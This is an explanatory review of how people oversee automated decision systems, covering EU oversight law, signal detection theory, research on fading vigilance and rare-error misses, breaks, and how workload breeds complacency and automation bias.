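# Human checking of automated decisions over long sessions: workload, reliance and alerts

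## What is a person asked to do when overseeing automated decisions?

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person monitors what a decision-making system produces and steps in when it goes wrong. Such systems assess claims for social benefits, score loan applicants, rank job candidates and suggest diagnoses. Some use machine learning, while others follow rules written by programmers. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes human oversight as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) considers oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. By that standard, a person who approves every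 decision and never catches an error is not providing effective oversight.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which EDPS quotes at length, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She thought that nobody could verify in real time that a computer was following its rules, and that the operator could at most judge whether its decisions looked acceptable. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, where the process continues while the operator thinks. Her conclusion is less severe for office work, where a person can reread a paper file and is more often limited by time.

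In an insurance office, for example, a system reads each claim and decides whether to pay and how much. One reviewer checks its decisions during a 480-minute shift and can accept, correct or reject them. The base rate of errors, which is the share of automated decisions that are wrong, is 2 percent. When a decision is wrong, she needs an average of 2 minutes of checking to find the error. This is the mean search time (κ); some errors take seconds to find and others take far longer. In the other 98 percent of files, there is no error to find, so she has to decide for herself when to stop looking.

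### Three arrangements

Under the strictest arrangement, no decision takes effect until the reviewer approves it. She opens each claim, looks for an error, stops looking at some point, and accepts, corrects or rejects the decision. This lets her stop a wrongful refusal before the letter goes out. But every claim takes up part of her 480 minutes, whether or not the decision was correct, so a longer queue leaves her less time to check each one.

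An office with too many claims to review each one first can let decisions take effect at once and have a reviewer inspect a sample. She reads fewer files and can read them properly. When she finds an error, she has to judge whether it is isolated or one of hundreds like it, and report to someone who can repair the system. A small sample gives her little evidence for this judgement. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 50 contains one error on average, and about 36 percent of such samples contain none (0.98 to the power of 50). EDPS also objects that sampling finds errors after they have done their damage, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample get no check at all. This lack of a check is worst where the system performs badly for one small group. EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with heavier sampling where the risk is high or the system's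 confidence is low.

Under the third possibility, the reviewer does other work until she gets an alert. She must then take up a case she has not been following, judge whether the alert is right, and act on it. She does not see anything that raises no alert. EDPS gives the example of a benefits system that calls a human when an applicant's income records conflict with the declared income. It also warns that a system can register high uncertainty and still continue without calling anyone if nobody built in a rule for handing over. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that this kind of monitoring needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones, so alerting the reviewer to everything unusual is not a solution.

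Writers often describe a human as "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when intervening on exceptions, and "over the loop" when reviewing aggregate performance, but usage varies. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* uses "on the loop" for a person who monitors the system's overall operation, which is a different job from answering alerts. Gaube and colleagues instead distinguish between continuous monitoring, scheduled monitoring and monitoring conditional on some event, and they expect organisations to combine several kinds. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects individual AI-generated reports, while a system designer watches many cases for a slow decline in the model's performance.

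### Counting hits and misses

In any arrangement, someone has to look at an output and decide whether it is wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed analysing that judgement with signal detection theory, which describes how an observer picks out a signal from background noise. Gaube and colleagues built the same idea into their framework. Here, the signal is a wrong decision and the noise is the ordinary irregularities in correct files.

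Suppose the claims reviewer goes through 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong. The counts here are illustrative.

| | Decision is wrong (20) | Decision is right (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | 15 hits | 49 false alarms |
| Reviewer accepts | 5 misses | 931 correct acceptances |

A hit is an error caught, a miss is an error let through, and a false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer wrongly treats as an error. A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 errors has a hit rate of 75 percent. If she also treats 49 of 980 correct outputs as errors, her false alarm rate is 5 percent.

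The theory separates two things that determine these rates. Sensitivity is how well she tells wrong decisions from right ones, regardless of how readily she objects. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual measure, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a distance in standard deviations along a normal curve. The reviewer's d′ is 0.67 − (−1.64), or about 2.3. A d′ of zero would mean that she objects to right and wrong decisions equally often.

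The response criterion is how much evidence she requires before she calls a decision wrong. Suppose her manager complains about needless objections and she becomes more cautious about objecting, while her sensitivity, or ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones, stays the same. If her false alarm rate drops to 1 percent, the same formula puts her hit rate at about 50 percent. False alarms fall from 49 to 10, and misses double from 5 to 10.

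When a reviewer loses sensitivity, hits fall and false alarms rise, whereas a stricter criterion lowers both. In principle, the counts can therefore show whether a reviewer has become less able to detect problems or more reluctant to flag them, but in practice they often can't. *Beyond detection rate* points out that if false alarms are close to zero from the start, they have no room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks the same as lower sensitivity. Much research on the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time on a monitoring task, has this weakness.

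Because the base rate of errors is low, 49 of the reviewer's 64 objections in the table are mistaken. Her verdict is right in 946 of 1,000 cases, but it would have been right in 980 if she had accepted every decision. An office that scores reviewers on their share of correct verdicts would therefore rank her below someone who accepted everything without reading it.

All this assumes that someone can tell which decisions are wrong. That is easy with a miscalculated payment. Langer and colleagues also want to cover unfair outputs, and they accept that an organisation must first choose a standard of fairness. Nobody can fill in the columns of the table until it does.

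Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant information must be available, the person must notice it, and the person must interpret it correctly. If the screen omits the medical report, the reviewer cannot tell that the system misread it. To intervene, the reviewer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible at that moment, with tolerable drawbacks.

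### Fading attention, complacency and automation bias

Every miss goes into the same cell of the table, whatever its cause. Three causes recur in the literature, and people often fail to distinguish them.

Attention fades with time on the task. At nine in the morning the claims reviewer notices that a treatment took place before the policy began, but at four in the afternoon she misses the same problem in a similar file, despite reading the page for just as long. Time on the task explains the miss even if she thoroughly distrusts the system.

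Complacency means checking an automated system less often than a stated standard requires, and missing failures as a result. Experimenters therefore have to say how much checking would have been enough. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the investigations that EDPS summarises, the safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car, was watching a television show on her phone. EDPS does not call this complacency, and a phone can distract even a driver who doesn't trust the car at all, but her conduct fits the definition. The US transport safety investigators also faulted Uber because its system did too little to detect or limit such distraction.

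Automation bias is following an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it, and it can occur even when the person looks at the case carefully. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested classification from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced readers and beginners, even though they had the mammogram in front of them. EDPS approves of having doctors commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. However, in an experiment with physicians, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* found that requiring an independent assessment did not make their oversight more effective, though it leaves open whether this might help in more realistic settings.

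### What EU law expects

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, providers (the companies that develop the systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

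Article 14 also names automation bias, but requires only that the design enable overseers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output. A reviewer can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it at the end of a long queue. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act unevenly divides responsibility for the problem between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. This matters because deployers control shift lengths, staffing and targets. Deployers have their own duty under Article 26, which *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, explains as an obligation to designate qualified staff to supervise each high-risk system. Article 14 sets no minimum checking time and no maximum rate of misses.

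None of this applies yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* lists the same two dates for the oversight duty.

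### Twelve mistaken assumptions

A law that requires effective oversight does not specify what makes it effective. EDPS, which expressly offers no legal interpretation, lists twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers too optimistic and argues against each. Two concern the technology, seven the interaction between people and machines, and three how people behave.

| Assumption | Counter-example |
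|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers foresaw | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky (2016) |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a human | Babylon Health's symptom checker failed to recognise serious conditions |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately after wrong AI suggestions |
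| With a human supervisor, the decision is not automated | Police in Durham often followed a tool that scored the risk of reoffending |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to alter England's exam-grading algorithm (2020) |
| Humans and machines together do better | Pilots struggled to override an automatic control on the Boeing 737 MAX |
| Operators have adequate means to override | Polish job-centre advisors could rarely correct a profiling algorithm |
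| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse treatments when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Oncologists lacked the time and tools to catch IBM Watson's unsafe recommendations |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training in a tool for assessing partner violence |
| Operators are able to do the task | The Uber safety driver in Tempe was not watching the road |
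| Operators have intentions that fit the role | Australian staff passed automated "Robodebt" notices without proper review |

The Polish and Australian cases are the most similar to the claims office. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisors could formally override it, but they had excessive workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia, the Robodebt system compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff could question the notices, but management set targets for volume. EDPS treats this as a problem of intentions. It could equally be seen as a problem of time, since even a well-intentioned clerk with a quota has little time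 to check each notice.

The evidence in the list is uneven. Only the mammogram and treatment-choice entries rest on controlled experiments; the treatment study had 220 clinicians. The other ten are case histories, most of them failures, so they show that an assumption can be false but not how often it is. A few are only loosely relevant. Babylon's tool, for example, advised patients directly, so the case is little evidence about reviewers. EDPS itself reports mixed findings on explanations, including a 2023 study in which they reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation was simple.

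The Durham case has a different weakness, which is that the rate at which people agree with a system doesn't show how well they check it. The same weakness affects a figure that EDPS takes from an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. They may have been rubber-stamping them, but even a flawless reviewer of a system that is wrong 2 percent of the time would agree with it in 98 percent of cases. To tell the difference, an auditor has to find out which recommendations were wrong and what the officers did with those.

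## Does attention fade over a long session of checking?

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that gave away German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter, describes his experiments as the first systematic attempt to study vigilance in the laboratory.

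In Mackworth (1948), participants watched a single clock hand that moved in small, equal steps and had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 double jumps per half hour, in two-hour sessions. At one step a second, fewer than 1 percent of steps were double jumps, so they were rarer than the errors in the claims office. Detection fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the session.

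Other laboratories found the same pattern, though the size of the fall varied. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, reproduces three curves from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85 to 75 percent in one experiment, and from around 70 to just above 50 percent in the other two. The timing varied less. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, performance usually stops falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half the loss comes in the first 15. A decline that levels off this early can't by itself explain why a claims reviewer would do worse at 4 p.m. than at 11 a.m. Tiredness and a growing queue may matter more over a whole shift.

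Mackworth also found that a telephone call during the session, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

### Three ways to miss more errors

Suppose that, over many sessions, the claims reviewer catches 75 percent of errors just after a break and 60 percent half an hour later. If 20 of 1,000 files are wrong, she would catch 15 of them at the first rate and 12 at the second. Several changes could cause this drop, and each would produce a different number of false alarms.

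| | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Measured d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after a break | 15 | 49 | 2.3 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 12 | 49 | 1.9 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 12 | 19 | 2.3 |
| Later, with one file in five not taken in | 12 | 39 | 2.0 |

Besides losing sensitivity or adopting a stricter criterion, she might open every file but take in only four out of five because her mind is elsewhere. She accepts the rest by default, so hits and false alarms both fall by a fifth. Her judgement is unchanged when she is paying attention, but the formula combines the files she took in with those she didn't, so the result looks like lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. *The vigilance decrement* traces this third possibility to a 1963 review by Jerison and Pickett, and warns that it is hard to distinguish from the other two with the usual measures.

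An office would want to know which of these is happening, because the remedies differ. Clearer screens might help with lower sensitivity, while a reviewer who has become too reluctant to object may need to hear how much harm a miss does. Neither does much for a reviewer whose mind has wandered. Even after 1,000 files, her counts may not show which it is, since chance alone could easily produce the difference between 49 and 39 false alarms.

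### The dispute over sensitivity

Psychologists began applying signal detection theory to vigilance in the early 1960s and soon got conflicting results. Broadbent and Gregory found that people's criterion became stricter over a session but their sensitivity did not fall. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Mackworth and Taylor's task was faster, with participants responding every 5 seconds rather than about once a minute or less. However, Broadbent and Gregory still found no loss of sensitivity when they repeated their work in 1965 with a flash every 3.5 seconds.

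Raja Parasuraman (1979) proposed that sensitivity falls only when a task combines a fast pace with a demand on memory. He distinguished simultaneous tasks, in which everything the person needs for the judgement is present at once, from successive tasks, in which the person compares each item with a remembered standard. His participants listened to sounds for 45 minutes, at either 15 or 30 a minute. In the simultaneous task, they listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. In the successive task, every sound was a tone, and they listened for one slightly louder than usual. They rated their confidence after each sound, so Parasuraman could estimate sensitivity without relying on a few false alarms alone.

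Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and pace, which is consistent with people adopting a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Sensitivity fell only in the fast successive task. *The vigilance decrement* questions whether memory is the reason, because the successive task also repeats nearly identical tones, and the brain may respond less and less to a repeated sound.

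The claims reviewer makes a simultaneous comparison when she has the policy and the invoice side by side, and a successive one when she relies on her memory of a normal bill. But she works far more slowly than people did in these experiments. John Swets reviewed the evidence up to 1977 and concluded that people may lose their ability to see what is wrong when items arrive every 2.5 seconds or faster. On this account, she is more likely to become reluctant to object than to lose that ability.

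See and colleagues (1995) found that loss of sensitivity was more common than this. Their meta-analysis covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Sensitivity fell in most conditions, with a mean effect size of 0.73 and a median of 0.55. These figures can be larger than ordinary effect sizes for the same fall, because See and colleagues divided each fall by the error variation in the experiment's time effect, which is often smaller than the variation between people.

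The results for slow tasks are more relevant to office work. When people judged letters or digits with all the information in front of them, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest pace to about 0.5 at the fastest, 60 items a minute. It rose to about 1.0 when people had to compare physical features, such as loudness, from memory. But pace made little difference when people judged letters or digits from memory, so working slowly may not protect a reviewer who relies on memory.

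Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity in modern experiments comes from the way researchers measure it. Many tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms, so a stricter criterion can look like lower sensitivity. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. In one group, the non-targets were all words for everyday objects. In the other, they also included some lures, which were words for animals without four legs. Sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups when they counted every response. When they compared only the targets with the lures, which did attract false alarms, they found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity.

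This is good evidence that the artefact exists, but the artefact doesn't explain all the findings in the literature. Fraulini and colleagues objected in 2017 to the theory and method, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the earlier work. For example, Parasuraman's fast successive task used confidence ratings and still showed a loss.

McCarley and Yamani (2021) tried to separate the causes by varying the signal's strength and plotting how often people reported it at each strength, early and late in the session. Lower sensitivity makes this curve less steep, because people distinguish weak signals from strong ones less well. A stricter criterion shifts the curve, because people need a stronger signal before they respond. Lapses lower its top end, because someone who isn't paying attention misses even an obvious signal. McCarley and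 Yamani found credible evidence of all three changes. But when Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a large earlier dataset, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity.

The most consistent finding across these studies is that people apply a stricter criterion as a session goes on. Sensitivity probably falls in some fast, difficult tasks, but the evidence for a similar loss in slow office work is weak. Lapses deserve more study, because older analyses would often have counted them as something else.

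### Why attention fades

One explanation is that monitoring uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them. This predicts that harder tasks will produce steeper declines, and that people will find monitoring tiring even when they appear to be doing very little. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019), a review of vigilance research, cites Warm, Dember and Hancock's conclusion that vigilance tasks are demanding and frustrating, and that "under load is a myth". The steeper decline at faster paces also fits this explanation.

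The evidence on complex tasks is less consistent. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. But Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed many signals throughout. If harder tasks simply used up a limited supply of attention, Adams's participants should have shown some of the largest declines.

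The underload explanation, by contrast, is that attention fades because the person has too little to do. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) applies it to cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Drivers often report a lower workload and a larger drop in engagement after automated driving than after manual driving. If the underload explanation is right, giving the person more to do should help, up to a point. It overlaps with the resource explanation, because McWilliams and Ward also describe a "passive fatigue" in which keeping one's mind on a dull task uses up attention.

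A third explanation is that people still have enough attention but lose control over where it goes (Thomson and colleagues, 2015). If this is right, their minds should wander more as a session continues, and the performance of those who control their attention better should decline less. Ariga and Lleras (2011) similarly proposed that people stop keeping the goal of the task active in their minds. In that case, even a very short interruption should help, because it makes them return to the goal.

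Studies of people supervising automation provide some evidence that attention drifts. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, asked 16 volunteers to watch an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles and to step in when it chose the wrong side. About every two minutes, the volunteers answered a question on a second screen about where their attention had been. They reported thinking about something unrelated to the task in 30 percent of answers during the first 10 minutes and 47 percent during the last 10 minutes of the 50-minute session.

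Each volunteer completed two short sessions, one with an autopilot that chose wrongly on 40 percent of trials and one with an autopilot that did so on 7 percent. They trusted the more reliable autopilot more, but their minds did not wander significantly more while they watched it. This supports treating fading attention and complacency as separate problems, although two short sessions with novices can't show how years of using a reliable system would affect people.

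The volunteers rated the work as undemanding, which fits underload better than exhaustion. When their minds wandered, they had smaller pupils, blinked more and rated mental demand even lower. They still caught about 23 of the 27 errors in the unreliable session and between 4 and 5 of the 5 in the reliable one. (The results section mistakenly swaps these figures, but only the unreliable session had more than five errors to catch.) Gouraud and colleagues did not design the experiment to test performance, and they do not report whether detection fell over time.

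Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, used a task closer to the claims reviewer's. Twelve volunteers judged whether an autopilot's actions were correct in sessions of about 90 minutes, with 8 to 92 seconds between actions. After longer waits, they responded more slowly, moved their eyes less often and held each gaze for longer. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and each gaze became shorter. This suggests that disengaging during a quiet spell is different from growing less alert, even if both look like inattention.

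The volunteers' accuracy, however, stayed at about 90 percent, with no credible change over the session. This may overstate how well they did, because they had a short break halfway through and Ficarella and colleagues left out the trials in which people gave no answer. Those trials made up at least a tenth of the total, and some were probably the lapses that matter most to an overseer. A program that used eye movements to predict whether the next response would be slow or fast was right at most 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A manager could not rely on such weak predictions to detect when a particular reviewer has stopped paying attention.

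Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, looked for signs of reduced vigilance in electrical recordings of the brain, first in students and then in professional air traffic controllers during realistic 45-minute simulations. Their method distinguished levels of vigilance in the controllers with up to 84 percent accuracy. It classifies only the state of the brain, however, and a controller in a less vigilant state may still notice the next conflict.

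None of the three explanations accounts for all of this. Donald Broadbent concluded decades ago that no single theory could, and *The vigilance decrement* reaches the same conclusion and suggests that several causes usually operate at once.

### When errors are rare

An alert reviewer can look directly at an error and still accept the decision because errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It doesn't depend on how long the reviewer has been working, though a long run of correct files can make it worse.

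In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. The claims office has a base rate of 2 percent, which is close to the rate at which people missed the most tools.

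When targets are rare, people seem to require more evidence before they say they have found one, and to stop searching sooner when they haven't. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying Target Prevalence Reveals Two Dissociable Decision Criteria in Visual Search*, argued that these are separate decisions. The claims reviewer makes both. She may see an odd date and decide it is probably nothing, or close the file before she reaches the page it is on.

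Signal detection theory shows why it can be reasonable to demand more evidence. Gawron gives the formula for the best criterion, called β. It expresses how many times more likely the evidence should be in a wrong file than in a right one before the reviewer objects:

β = (share of right decisions ÷ share of wrong decisions) × (value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

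If half of all decisions were wrong and the stakes on both sides were equal, the best criterion, β, would be 1. If only 2 percent are wrong and the stakes are still equal, β is 0.98 ÷ 0.02, or 49, so the checker should object only if what she sees is at least 49 times as likely in a wrong file as in a right one. But the stakes are rarely equal, and if hits and misses together matter 49 times as much as correct acceptances and false alarms, the best β is 1 again.

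The reviewer with 15 hits and 49 false alarms has a β of about 3, so she is treating missed errors as much worse than needless objections. When her hits fall to 12 and her false alarms to 19, her β rises to about 8. Someone who thought the two mistakes were equally bad would call this an improvement, but the people whose claims are affected by the errors she misses probably would not.

She also objects less often relative to the number of errors in the files, down from 64 objections for every 20 errors at first to 31 now. Craig (1978) found this pattern when he reanalysed 30 published studies. People often begin a session expecting more signals than they will get, then reduce their responses towards the actual number. Some of the apparent decline in attention may therefore be people learning how often signals occur.

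This learning can go too far. Gawron describes a "vicious circle" hypothesis, in which a person who has become cautious misses weak signals, concludes that signals are rarer than they are, and becomes more cautious still. The claims reviewer is vulnerable to this because nobody tells her about the errors she has missed.

Training people on too many errors may start the decline in attention. Gawron reports that operators who see many signals in training expect as many at work, and that their performance declines more steeply when signals turn out to be rarer. Training with fewer signals reduced the problem. However, *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals performed better later, whatever the signal rate they then faced. Both claims can be true, since a person can perform better at first and still decline faster, but they leave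 an office with conflicting advice on training.

The low-prevalence effect also appears outside the laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12 percent. They may also have been more careful because they knew it was a test, but the size of the difference suggests that experts are affected too. A later section on inspections discusses one possible response, adding known errors to raise the apparent base rate.

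### From signals to whole cases

Most vigilance experiments use signals that vanish almost at once. If participants in Mackworth's clock test glanced away during a double jump, they missed it. A claim stays on the screen until the reviewer closes it, so she can recover from a lapse by rereading it. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a session when signals do not disappear. This is a strong reason to be cautious about applying the clock test results to paperwork.

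Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, think attention also fades in real jobs. They cite a review in which performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes among military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding staff. They argue that human attention may have a biological limit that training and motivation cannot raise very far, and that passively watching an AI system for rare failures is among the worst jobs to give a person.

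Sharpe and colleagues make a reasonable case for caution in their position paper, but they overstate one piece of evidence. They report effect sizes (partial eta squared) above 0.70 and conclude that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. Partial eta squared leaves out variation that the analysis has already assigned to other causes, typically including stable differences between people, so it can be very high even if time on task explains a modest part of the overall variation. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that experienced operators can sometimes compensate, and that laboratory results do not always transfer to work settings.

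The best test of whether these findings transfer comes from breast screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. Readers work through cases in batches, and if both follow the same order, they reach the last cases when both may be less attentive. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a remedy in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection*. For half the batches, the second reader went through the cases in the opposite order, so that any drop in the two readers' attention would affect different women.

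The trial covered nearly 1.2 million women, 46 screening centres and 360 readers. Readers found cancer in 0.88 percent of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87 percent when they worked in the same order, a difference that chance could easily explain. They recalled 4.14 percent and 4.17 percent of women for further tests, respectively.

Reversing the order did not help, but it is unclear why. Readers may not have weakened within a batch, or they may have weakened and the second reader made up for it in either order. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) went back to the data to see how readers changed with time on task, and found no vigilance decrement. As readers went on, they worked faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in the share of cancers they found, and their performance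 improved by the measures of signal detection theory.

For the claims reviewer, this evidence should count for more than the clock test, because the readers judged whole cases that stayed on the screen, errors were rare, and misses had serious consequences. But the readers were specialists who knew that a colleague would read the same images. A clerk who works through a queue alone, with little training and no second reader, may not do as well. The trial also didn't measure reliance on automation, because the readers examined the mammograms themselves rather than checking a machine's decisions.

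### Breaks and rotation

Breaks work well in classic vigilance tasks. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment by Jenkins (1958) in which people watched for double steps on a clock-like device while also responding to flashes of light. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double steps and responded more slowly over time. A 30-second interruption every 5 minutes greatly reduced both effects. That year, McCormack also found that an interruption after 40 minutes made people respond faster again, and that a longer interruption helped more.

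The benefits look smaller in studies of a wider range of work. *"Give Me a Break!"* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples, with 2,335 participants, to examine breaks of up to 10 minutes. Breaks made people feel more energetic, by about 0.36 standard deviations, and less tired, by about 0.35. The effect on performance was 0.16, which was not statistically significant. Longer breaks helped performance more, and short ones did little for mentally demanding tasks. A reviewer may therefore feel more energetic and less tired after a five-minute break without catching noticeably more errors.

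Rotating between tasks has a similar rationale but much less direct evidence. Switching from checking claims to answering letters might restore attention by interrupting the monotony, or it might just replace one tiring task with another. Sharpe and colleagues call for trials that compare structured rotation with efforts to improve people's attention, and they note that there are no agreed limits, based on vigilance research, on how long anyone should monitor continuously. Without such trials, an office has no reliable estimate of how much rotation helps, but it could compare rotas itself by recording how many known errors its reviewers catch under each one.

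## How does a heavier workload change the checking of each output?

A claims reviewer's workload can grow in two ways. If her queue rises from 120 files a shift to 240, the average time she can give each file falls from 4 minutes to 2, however well she concentrates. If the queue stays at 120 but she also has to answer the phone, she must divide her attention and may neglect either job.

Psychologists have long studied divided attention by giving people several cockpit tasks at once and counting the failures they miss. The evidence on long queues and short deadlines is more scattered, and much of it measures something other than missed errors.

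### Other tasks done alongside

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people worked on a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 24 adults that appears to be the first of these two. The participants used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, and switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel in two tanks at a set level. They were also responsible for four gauges, which a computer normally watched for them.

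The pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from its normal position 16 times every 10 minutes. If the computer detected the fault, it lit a red warning light and fixed the fault within 4 seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to spot the fault and press a key.

For some participants, the computer's reliability was constant. It caught either 14 or 9 of every 16 faults, which left two or seven for the person to find. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first 10 minutes, but after that the variable-reliability group found significantly more of the faults the computer had missed. Their detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth 10-minute block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. When the computer stopped catching faults altogether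 in the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

In experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, a computer with constant reliability made people miss faults only when other work competed for their attention. When the researchers took away the joystick and the fuel pumps, leaving only the gauges to watch, people detected faults very efficiently whether the computer's reliability was constant or varied. With the other tasks in place, it made no significant difference whether the constant reliability was high or low, so having more faults to find did not by itself keep people watching.

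Vigilance research might suggest the opposite result, since watching four gauges is duller than flying, but the sessions lasted only half an hour and faults were frequent. In some respects, the experiment exaggerates the problem for office work. The experimenters told people to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, though they warned that it was not completely reliable. People who neglected the gauges were therefore partly following instructions. Missed faults also disappeared after 10 seconds, whereas a claim stays on the screen.

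The 1992 report also includes an experiment in which the computer took over one task at a time for 10 minutes. When it took over the steering or the fuel, people responded faster to faults on the gauges, which they watched without its help. They were also somewhat more accurate, though that result was borderline. The benefit shrank with practice, so relieving a reviewer of other duties may help most while she is new to the job.

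Practice seems to help people less when they are supervising a machine. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Sending reviewers on a course is therefore unlikely to help much when their workload increases.

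*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that also found automation bias in people with only one task, possibly because the automated output was hard to verify. A reviewer who only checks claims could still accept a wrong decision because proving it wrong would take too long.

Most of these experiments compare two levels of load. *Understanding the Effect of Workload on Automation Use for Younger and Older Adults* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2011) used three, with an automated aid that was right 70 percent of the time. Under high load, younger adults performed worse and followed the aid's alarms more often, even when doing so hurt their performance. Older adults also performed worse under load, but they followed the aid about as often at every level. Parasuraman and Riley, in a survey of how people use and misuse automation, warn that large differences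 between individuals make its use hard to predict. In a busy office, one reviewer could therefore start to follow the system more, while another makes more mistakes but follows it no more than before.

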